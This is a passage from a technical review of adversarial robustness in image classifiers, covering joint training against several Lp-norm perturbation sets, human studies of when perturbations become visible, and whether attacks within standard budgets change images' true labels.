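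The hull result is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, because the theorem shows that a model may be unable to withstand both the cube and the cross-polytope, while Croce and Hein describe what follows if it can. Together, the two results suggest that the main difficulty is resisting L1 and L-infinity attacks at once, and that a model that does so should gain much of its L2 robustness as a result. The dual-norm formula also suggests that resisting both is difficult, since L1 and L-infinity attacks do the most damage to opposite kinds of linear model.

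### Transfer experiments from 2019

Researchers began testing these ideas systematically in 2019, on models that are weak by current standards. For *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes at full resolution, each against one kind of attack at one budget. The five kinds were L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores, and elastic distortions that bend the picture. Kang and colleagues then tested every network against 32 attacks of these kinds.

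L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under all the others. Kang and colleagues took this as some evidence that L2 is the better set to train against. Robustness to elastic distortions transferred worst. Training against the stronger distortions lowered accuracy under every other kind of attack.

L2 training probably did well partly because the L2 budgets were generous. When Kang and colleagues compared a cube with an L2 ball, the ball's radius was 77% of the distance from the cube's centre to its corners. For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, that figure is 29%, so L2 training with those budgets covers far less of what an L-infinity attacker can do.

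Tramèr and Boneh also tried to train single models against several perturbation sets. For each training image they ran every attack, then trained either on all the results or only on the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10 they used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images still classified correctly under attack.

| Training | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
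|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, all results | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, most damaging result | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If gaining one kind of robustness did not reduce the other, one model might match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best joint model fell about five points short, which shows a trade-off, but a much smaller one than the total conflict in the theorem. Its union accuracy was close to its L1 accuracy, so it classified most of the images that it got right under the L1 attack correctly under the other attack too. The L1 figures may be too high, however, because these tests relied partly on SLIDE, an attack that later work showed to be weak.

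The results on MNIST were much worse. Separate models reached 91.1% under L-infinity, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2, but the best joint model had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to the thresholding filters that networks learn on MNIST when trained against the cube. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it and so doesn't guide gradient-based attacks toward these changes. Attacks that used only the network's predictions did find them and cut its accuracy to about 12%.

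The jointly trained MNIST models also masked their gradients, and only because of this did they seem to resist the L1 and L2 attacks used in training. A union test therefore needs attacks that work without gradients, since a defence against one norm can make the standard gradient-based search fail under another.

Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who splits the perturbation budget between an L-infinity change and an L1 change. Against a linear classifier, this is no more effective than using the better of the two alone, for the same reason that the hull result holds. Against the best CIFAR-10 model, it lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining L-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts had a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of a model trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. Testing norms one at a time therefore misses relatively little if the attacker can only mix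 norms, but more if the attacker can also rotate or shift the image.

### Training on the two extreme norms

In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter merged the three attacks into one. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), tries an L-infinity step, an L2 step and an L1 step at each iteration and keeps whichever raises the loss most. They reported a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10. According to *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, stronger attacks reduced this to 41.4%.

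In that paper, Croce and Hein used the hull result to drop L2 from training. Their method, E-AT, attacks each batch of images under either L-infinity or L1, and more often picks the norm under which the model currently makes more errors. They compared it with the alternatives on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, at the usual budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The accuracies below are percentages.

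| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 |
| L2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | 153 |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | 195 |
| Most damaging of three attacks | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

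E-AT used no L2 attacks in training, yet the resulting model's accuracy under L2 attacks came within about two percentage points of that of a model trained specifically against them. Likewise, when training used the most damaging of three attacks, the L-infinity attack was selected most often, the L1 attack three to four times less often, and the L2 attack almost never.

On MNIST, the usual L-infinity and L1 budgets of 0.3 and 10 give a hull radius of about 1.7, which is smaller than the usual L2 budget of 2. E-AT reached 56.4% accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for a method that samples all three attacks at random. The hull formula therefore seems useful for predicting when training also needs to include L2 attacks, even though the networks are far from affine.

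A network trained against one norm can also gain robustness to another with little extra training. Croce and Hein (2021) started with a very large network that scored 65.6% under L-infinity, 66.9% under L2 and 8.1% under L1. Three epochs of E-AT raised the L1 score to 58.3% and the L2 score to 78.2%, but lowered the L-infinity score to 54.3%, for a union accuracy of 51.2%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1, one epoch raised a transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its L-infinity score by about five points. The method did poorly on a small CIFAR-10 network without any adversarial training, where three epochs gave a union accuracy of 29.8% and cut clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%. Training against a single norm evidently helps a network become robust to the others, even when its initial scores under those norms are close to zero.

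### Union accuracy in 2026

With the standard optimiser and the usual budgets, a small CIFAR-10 network in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* reached a union accuracy of 8.05% after training against L-infinity only, 17.10% after training against L1 only and 40.37% after training against both. These results are close to those that Croce and Hein obtained five years earlier.

*S2O* reports both higher and lower union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same kind of network at other budgets. Accuracy is 59.9% with L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets of 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and 37.5% with budgets of 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The limiting norm is L1 in the first case and L2 in the second, whereas at the usual budgets it is L-infinity. Union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing all three budgets.

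The same comparison also tests the hull formula, and it shows that a guaranteed radius smaller than the test budget is a warning sign but doesn't always lead to a weakness. At the larger budgets, the formula guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.61 against a test budget of 1.5, and the method of Croce and Hein scored 25.5% under L2 while the other methods scored between 35.7% and 37.6%. At the smaller budgets, the guaranteed radius is 0.31 against a test budget of 0.5, but the method scored 64.1%, in line with the others.

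Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start with one network trained against L1 and another trained against L-infinity. They find a path between the two sets of weights and pick four networks along it, one each for clean images, L1, L2 and L-infinity. They then build a single network that has four versions, called experts, of each of the most sensitive layers, and a small router chooses among them for each image. The table shows their results, with union accuracies for MSD in the last column.

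| Dataset | Budgets (L-infinity, L2, L1) | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Union, MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 58.34 | 19.71 | 36.48 | 28.40 | 18.23 | 15.21 |
| ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2, 75 | 73.58 | 41.96 | 54.34 | 67.62 | 39.65 | 35.84 |

On CIFAR-100, the model still classifies fewer than one image in five correctly when the attacker can choose among the three norms. The better figure for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, is partly due to a small L1 budget. An L1 attack with a budget of 75 lowers the model's accuracy by only six points, and Croce and Hein had used a budget of 255 on images of similar size.

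Attackers can also target the router. Zhang and Wang tried an L-infinity attack that steers an image towards the expert specialised in L1 and then makes that expert misclassify it. Accuracy under this attack was 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. Because the attack stays inside the same cube, the model's true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 appears to be no higher than 14.58%, in which case it would no longer lead MSD. On ImageNet-100 it would still lead by about two points. AutoAttack did not reveal this weakness because it does not target the router.

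### Which single-norm training carries over best

Training against L-infinity alone carries over worst to the union of the three sets, because it gives models almost no robustness to L1 perturbations. On the small CIFAR-10 network, L1 training had the highest union accuracy, at 22.1%, with L2 training close behind. On a wider network, L2 training reached 31.3% and L1 training 30.7%, a difference within the noise. L1 training had a higher average over the three norms than L2 training on both networks. On ImageNet, an L2-trained network had a union accuracy of 13.5%, while an L-infinity-trained network of the same design had 0.0%. These rankings depend on the budgets, and a larger L1 or L2 budget in training would probably change them.

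The ranking changes after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, networks first trained against L-infinity had the best union accuracy after three epochs of E-AT. Croce and Hein suggest that this is because L-infinity is the hardest of the three sets at those budgets, so training against it first helps.

L1 training also carries over better than L-infinity training to some attacks that no norm describes well. Croce and Hein (2021) tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against eight such attacks, including changes to a few pixels, small patches, coloured frames, artificial fog and elastic distortions. Under patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the L1-trained network scored 41.3% and the L-infinity-trained one 21.6%, as one might expect when an attack makes large changes to a small area. The share of images that survived all eight attacks was 2.0% after L-infinity training, 4.5% after L2, 8.6% after L1 and 15.9%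 after E-AT. Training against more norms therefore helped even with attacks outside the norm balls, although the E-AT network still failed on more than four fifths of the images.

Robustness may carry over better from norm-bounded attacks to other kinds of change than in the reverse direction. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks and fine-tuned it on a sequence of attacks, three epochs at a time. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the visible distortions they tried, such as blur and fog, but training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Over the whole sequence, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains.

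### Whether a cube score can stand in for the others

A network's robustness to L-infinity attacks barely predicts its robustness to L1 attacks. Five of the strongest L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 scored between 50.9% and 65.6% under L-infinity attacks, but only between 5.0% and 10.8% under L1 attacks, which concentrate their changes in fewer values. An improvement of about 15 points on the standard L-infinity benchmark came with a gain of at most a few points in L1 robustness.

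The cube is a better guide to L2 robustness on CIFAR-10, where the same five networks scored between 59.4% and 67.2% under L2 attacks. It is less reliable on ImageNet, where two networks with nearly equal L-infinity scores differed widely under L2 attacks. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a convolutional network scored 36.7% and a transformer 35.6%. At an L2 budget of 2, the convolutional network scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%.

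For models trained against both L1 and L-infinity, the cube score is close to the union accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the two differ by less than two points for all three methods, because nearly every image still classified correctly under the L-infinity attack is also classified correctly under the others. But relying on this agreement requires knowing how a model was trained, and benchmarks exist partly to avoid such assumptions.

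Ranking models by L-infinity accuracy alone also gives groups that want a high rank a reason not to train for broader robustness. Three epochs of E-AT raised the large network's union accuracy by 43 points but lowered its L-infinity accuracy by 11, so it would have dropped well down a leaderboard that shows only the L-infinity score.

Testing all three norms takes at most about three times as much computation as testing one, and it can take less because an image that has already failed under one norm needs no further attacks. Testers can also skip L2 when its budget is well below the hull radius, although the ImageNet transformer and convolutional network show that L2 scores are still informative for models trained on the cube alone. The L1 search is the slowest part. In their ImageNet training, Croce and Hein gave L1 attacks 15 steps and the others five, which raised the time per epoch from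 about 6 hours to 20. They still tested their large CIFAR-10 networks under all three norms, using 1,000 images and only the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack.

Running the attacks for all three norms on every training image roughly triples the time per epoch, and Tramèr and Boneh note that the computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types. E-AT avoids nearly all of this extra computation by running one attack per batch, but it loses one or two points of union accuracy.

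Agreeing on the radii is harder than doing the computation. In 2023, Dai and colleagues published MultiRobustBench, a benchmark for several kinds of attack, but papers from 2026 still report union accuracy at different sets of radii. Union accuracy alone also doesn't show which norm caused the failures, and this can change with the radii, as it does in *S2O*. Testers can show this by also publishing the accuracy for each of the three norms, which they have to compute anyway.

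## Experiments on whether people notice changes inside the cube

The radii could be set by testing which changes people notice. If, for some norm, observers noticed every change larger than a certain distance and missed every smaller one, that norm would be a natural choice, with that distance as the budget. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* They first surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks by pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason.

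The hypothesis they tested reads

$$\exists\, p\;\; \forall x\;\; \exists\, r(x):\qquad \text{an observer notices } \delta \iff \lVert\delta\rVert_p \ge r(x).$$

The norm must be the same for every image $x$, but the radius $r(x)$ may vary. This radius is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change an observer reports seeing. The hypothesis is less restrictive than a benchmark, which applies one radius to all images.

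### How Sen and colleagues measured thresholds

The researchers used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and changed each photograph in ten ways. Eight of the changes moved every affected colour value by the same number of grey levels, making dark values lighter and light values darker. These eight differed in how many values they changed (1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203), whether they changed only red or all three colours, and whether the changed pixels formed a rectangle, were scattered or covered the animal's eyes. The other two changes came from the fast gradient sign method and PGD.

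Participants recruited online pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. They could step back to see the original again. For the eight uniform patterns, they could give up if they still saw no difference at 128 grey levels. Sen and colleagues checked participants' attention with four extra trials in which the picture suddenly became noisy at step 20. They kept only the 42 of 68 people who stopped within two steps of that point all four times.

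### Why no norm fits

On the cat picture, the median participant noticed a change to an 8-by-12-pixel rectangle at 35 grey levels and a change to a 101-by-101-pixel rectangle at 12 grey levels. If people judged by L-infinity, the two thresholds would be equal. Converting the thresholds to other norms gives the following sizes, in grey levels.

| Norm | Small rectangle | Large rectangle | Larger ÷ smaller |
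|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| L3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

A norm with $p$ of about 4.4 would make these two thresholds equal, so this comparison can't rule out every norm. Sen and colleagues therefore compared patterns that change the same number of values. Moving $s$ values by $a$ grey levels each gives a change of size

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

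Two patterns with the same $s$ and $a$ have the same $p$-norm for every $p$, so if a $p$-norm determined what people notice, they would notice both patterns on an image at the same $a$. On the cat picture, the median threshold was 62 grey levels for 288 scattered red values and 37 for 288 red values around the eyes. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. Changing $p$ can't explain it, and neither can changing the radius, since both patterns are on the same image.

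In the panda picture, participants noticed a change to the large rectangle at a median of 6 grey levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. At the standard budget of 8/255, most participants would therefore have noticed the rectangle change and missed the whole-image change. Yet at equal strength, the whole-image change includes everything in the rectangle change and more, so it can't be smaller under any norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the rectangle's edge stood out against the black and white fur.

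People noticed the two real attacks at smaller sizes. The median threshold for the fast gradient sign attack on the panda was 1,068,581 in L1, an average of 4.0 grey levels per value. For PGD on the macaw, the L2 threshold was equivalent to a typical change of 2.0 grey levels per value, compared with 8.5 for the even change to the whole picture.

Among the measures they tried, L3 came closest to giving all the just noticeable changes the same size, but it still fitted poorly. On the panda, the L3 thresholds for the large rectangle and the whole image differ by a factor of 3.3. Another $p$ might also have fitted better if they had chosen different patterns, so this result is a weak reason to adopt L3 as a benchmark.

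The experiment used only three photographs, so it can refute a universal rule but can't establish typical thresholds. The participants also knew that the picture would change, watched it change and could return to the original. Someone checking uploads usually has no original for comparison and would probably miss more changes. The results still count against the norms, because the viewing conditions were the same for every pattern.

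### What makes a change visible

Human vision responds mainly to contrast, the difference in brightness between neighbouring areas. An even change across the whole picture creates no new edges, but the same change made only inside a rectangle does. The visual system also pools signals from nearby points, so people can detect a weaker change if it covers a larger patch, as they did with the rectangles on the cat.

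Whether people notice a change also depends on how fine its pattern is. People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of visual angle, and much less sensitive to finer ones. On an ordinary desktop screen seen from 60 centimetres, a degree covers about 40 pixels, so noise that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats about 20 times per degree and is hard to see. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image sevenfold lowers this to about three repeats per degree, near the eye's peak sensitivity, without changing the noise's L-infinity size.

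Texture can hide a change, an effect called masking. Noise that disappears in grass or fur can be obvious in a clear sky. *VIP* (2025), which describes an attack that hides parts of a picture from vision-language models, reports better image quality with no fixed budget than with an L-infinity budget of 0.2. It attributes this to texture, which strongly affects visibility and so makes the right budget vary from region to region.

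Whether people notice a change depends partly on its colour, though the norms treat all three colours alike. Green light contributes roughly 70% of the brightness of white on a standard screen, red about 20% and blue less than 10%. The eye also resolves fine detail in brightness better than in colour, which is why JPEG files often store colour at lower resolution. In the panda image, people noticed scattered changes at a median of 31 grey levels when all three colours of a pixel changed, but at 57.5 when the same number of values changed in red alone.

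### How often people notice attacks at a fixed budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often people notice an attack at a given radius. They showed online workers an ImageNet photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, in random order, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. The workers then said whether the pictures were the same or different. The table gives the share of pairs they called different, from a study with about 14,000 judgements.

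| Attack | Budgets | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2, 4 and 8 grey levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to the numbers stored by JPEG | three levels | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small spatial distortions | three levels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | three levels | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Workers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. After adjustment for these false alarms, about 3% noticed the L-infinity attack at 2 grey levels, 7% at 4 and 36% at 8. Laidlaw and colleagues generated each attack against a network trained to resist it, and attacks on other networks may look different.

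These results give a way to match radii by visibility. On ImageNet, changes within a cube of radius 4/255 were about as visible as changes within an L2 ball of radius 4.7. Croce and Hein paired the same cube with an L2 ball of radius only 2, so their L-infinity attacker could probably make more noticeable changes than their L2 attacker.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared ways of predicting these judgements. The best was LPIPS, which feeds both images through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the network, the average LPIPS distance for each attack and budget correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. L2 distance did worse, as did SSIM, an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. But a correlation between averages is weak evidence of how well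 LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to a particular image.

Sen and colleagues had found that both SSIM and a network-based distance fitted people's thresholds badly. On the macaw, the just noticeable PGD change had a median network distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. However, they measured this distance in the last hidden layer of the network that PGD was attacking, and an attack that changes a network's answer usually changes that layer's activations a lot. The poor fit is therefore weaker evidence against measuring distance with a different network. Researchers have since built attacks and training methods around LPIPS.

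Three later studies used different tasks. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to identify the altered image among photographs of faces. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge bird photographs one at a time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a similar task with a newer attack on vision-language models.

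| Study | Measure | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Pairs called different | 11% | 39% |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Correct choices | about chance | 60.8% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Attacked images called altered | more than half | over 80% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Attacked images called altered | not tested | 27.4% |

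The procedure probably contributed to the high figures for birds. Participants saw two examples of altered images beside clean ones, then judged ten photographs in five versions each, so they could compare versions from memory. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. In the 8/255 test of the 2026 study, people called only 6.9% of clean images altered, so even the figure of 27.4% reflects some real detection.

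Attacks within one cube can also differ greatly in visibility. In a second test from the 2026 study, ten people each saw 40 images, each attacked at 16/255 by one of four methods, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the remaining two. These rates are relative because everyone had to pick half the images.

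A researcher's own impression of when an attack becomes visible seems a poor basis for a budget, because informal estimates have exceeded the levels at which people noticed attacks on screen in the controlled studies. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) inspected a few hundred images themselves for *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* and estimated that an evenly spread sign attack becomes visible at about 15 grey levels. An attack concentrated on the main object became visible only when its largest change reached about 100. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and chose 16/255 as an imperceptible level by majority vote.

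### Computed distances at 8/255

Many papers now report computed distances instead of testing observers. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used LPIPS and SSIM to compare an 8/255 attack with two harmless operations. Lower LPIPS and higher SSIM mean the result is closer to the original.

| Change to the image | LPIPS | SSIM |
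|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| JPEG re-encoding at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS score is about eleven times that of the JPEG re-encoding and slightly lower than that of the crop. But the crop is a poor guide to visibility. It shifts edges by a pixel or two, which lowers SSIM sharply, yet few people would notice the shift without comparing the pictures closely. An attack with a similar LPIPS score adds noise, which may be easier to see. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that their attack is visible on a minority of images under close inspection.

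Computed perceptual distances also vary widely within one cube. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks on street scenes at 8/255 and reports that one had 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other. It attributes the gap to the share of pixels changed, 99.3% versus 61.3%. The two shares differ by a factor of only 1.6, so the pattern of the changes probably matters too.

The cube's limit on each value seems to reduce measured distortion. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that capping the change to any single value lowered the median LPIPS distance of two L1 attacks on ImageNet, by 68% for one with a cap of 4/255 and by 38% for the other with a cap of 8/255. *RAID* (2025) reports average LPIPS scores of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255. None of these scores come from human observers, and neither paper treats a low score as proof that people can't see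 a change.

### Whether the cube needs only to be sufficient

A defender of the cube can accept that no norm matches perception and still argue that a benchmark may leave out many invisible changes, as long as every change it includes is invisible. Any failure inside the cube would then come from a change that a person could not have noticed. Laidlaw and colleagues come close to this position when they describe the usual L2 and L-infinity sets as nearly contained in the set of imperceptible changes.

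The argument holds reasonably well at 2/255, where people called attacked pairs different only slightly more often than identical pairs. At 4/255, the standard ImageNet budget, it holds for brief comparisons and for faces, but not for the bird photographs. At 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, people noticed a substantial share of attacks in all four studies, but none of the studies used CIFAR-10 images. The visibility of changes to such small images will depend heavily on how much the viewer enlarges them.

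Strictly, the argument also requires every change in the cube to be invisible, but these studies measured how often people noticed particular attacks. The rectangle on the panda shows that a cube can contain a visible change even if most attacks in it are hard to see. In a smooth sky, people can see the boundary between two areas that differ by a single grey level on a good display. Every change is certain to be invisible only if the budget is below one grey level, which is the limit of 8-bit storage that Goodfellow and colleagues started from.

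A cube that small would leave out many changes that people also miss. In the cat image, the median participant didn't notice the scattered red dots until they had changed by 62 grey levels, 31 times a budget of 2/255. A good score on the small cube would therefore give little assurance against other hidden attacks. If nobody inspects the images before the model classifies them, an attacker's changes don't need to be hidden, as long as they leave the true label the same.

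## Experiments on whether the true label survives inside the cube

When an attack changes the true label of an image, a robustness test can underestimate or overestimate a model's robustness. Suppose the attack has turned a handwritten 3 into something people read as a 5. A model that predicts 5 is then correct, but the test counts it as fooled. The test also scores a model that still predicts 3 as robust, although that prediction is now wrong.

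### Models that are too stable

The usual adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing the true label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't. They call such images invariance-based adversarial examples, and they take the true label to be the one people would give.

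An attack that looks for one kind of failure can miss the other. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier ignores ten of each point's 500 coordinates when it estimates the distance from the centre, yet it labels nearly all ordinary test points correctly. If an attacker moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, the classifier still labels it "inner". The usual attack, which has to keep the point on its own sphere, finds no errors for points on the inner sphere. For points on the outer sphere, only the usual attack works.

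Training against a perturbation set rewards a model for giving one answer throughout the set, so it can make invariance errors more likely. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that the two kinds of failure trade off against each other. The conflict would disappear if researchers measured changes by a distance $D$ that always puts images with the same true label closer together than images with different ones. Writing $O(x)$ for the true label of $x$, this means

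$$O(x)=O(x_1)\ne O(x_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad D(x,x_1)<D(x,x_2).$$

None of the norms separates changes that preserve the true label from changes that alter it. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball beside a strawberry. A change with an L2 length of 24.3 is nearly imperceptible, but another with a length of 23.2 removes the ball. A model that gives the same answer for every change up to 24.3 will answer "tennis ball" when there is no ball, and a budget small enough to exclude the second change also excludes the first. Finding a distance that avoids this problem would be as hard as finding a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by comparing it with one labelled example per class and choosing the closest.

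### Handwritten digits at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4

To change the true label of an MNIST digit automatically, Jacobsen and colleagues searched the training set for a digit of another class that resembled the original after being rotated, shifted, sheared or resized. They then moved each pixel of the original towards this match by at most 0.3. The search doesn't use the model under test. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked digits with a limit of 0.4 per pixel and altered some by hand.

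| Budget | Automatic attack: digits that changed class for people | Changed by hand: digits that changed class for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 21% includes every digit for which the most common answer differed from the original label. The 2019 study used 40 raters and 100 attacked digits. At least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for only 14 digits and kept the original label for 74. So most digits kept their original label under this attack at 0.3, and some of the changed ones were ambiguous.

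Nearly every model gave the original label to the digits that did change. One network, trained against L2 attacks, got one digit right. The others, including an ordinary network with no robust training, got none, so these results don't show that robust training made matters worse. Attacks that changed only a few pixels gave better evidence that it did. An ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the digits whose class had changed, compared with 38% for a network designed to resist such attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later found that models trained for greater robustness also made more invariance errors.

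They also tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. These are exactly the shares of digits that hadn't changed class, as one would expect from a model that never changes its answer. The certificate was sound, but it guaranteed a wrong answer on the digits that had changed class.

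The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 77 and 102 grey levels, roughly ten and thirteen times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A budget of 0.4 is also close to 0.5, at which an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey. The MNIST results therefore show that a benchmark can set its budget too high, but they don't show whether 8/255 is too high for photographs.

### Photographs at three times the standard budget

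In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label CIFAR-10 photographs or MNIST digits, choosing from ten classes. One group saw clean images, another saw images altered with the aim of fooling only the model, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount with the aim of misleading people as well. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so participants couldn't carry over an answer from the original.

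For the photographs, Sharif and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They used SSIM, the older similarity formula, to steer each attack towards images that looked either more or less like the original. For the digits, a member of the team made the misleading versions in a photo editor. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Images | Size of the change | Clean | Meant to fool the model | Meant to mislead people too |
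|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| MNIST, number of changed pixels | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |

People who saw the misleading digits were nearly as confident as those who saw clean ones, so they evidently saw a different digit. Average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale for the misleading L-infinity photographs, so many participants probably couldn't tell what those pictures showed, rather than clearly seeing something else.

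An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the standard, and an L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that a smaller budget might make it impossible to fool people. In their results, accuracy at the same budget was 43 points lower when the attack targeted people than when it targeted only the model.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues tested their best model on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard attack, at the standard budget. The model classified 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team then labelled the other 2,629 attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. They also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater and got 44% of them right.

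An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. The second condition requires high confidence because a correct answer given with low confidence may be a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid, so the attack apparently destroyed the label in 28% of the model's failures, or 7.3% of the whole test set.

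On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because they seem to show an object of the wrong class. In one example, an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images are ambiguous and show no clear object.

Their estimate of human performance combines the two groups of images. On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 failures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get all 7,371 of the model's successes right, so the estimate is

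$$\frac{7371+1675}{10000}\approx 90.46\%.$$

The assumption is generous, because Sharif and colleagues' participants labelled only 91 to 93% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. However, the images the model gets right under attack are probably easier than average.

Some of the remaining errors were not caused by the attack. The three raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the clean versions. Those errors amount to 3 to 4% of the test set, out of a total human error of 9.5%. The model itself misclassifies 6.3% of test images before any attack. Many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels.

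To measure the model's accuracy on valid images alone, Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images and divided the model's 7,371 successes by the remaining 9,273. This raised the robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the model is still about 17 points behind people, almost the same gap as before.

### The matching plateau in the scaling laws

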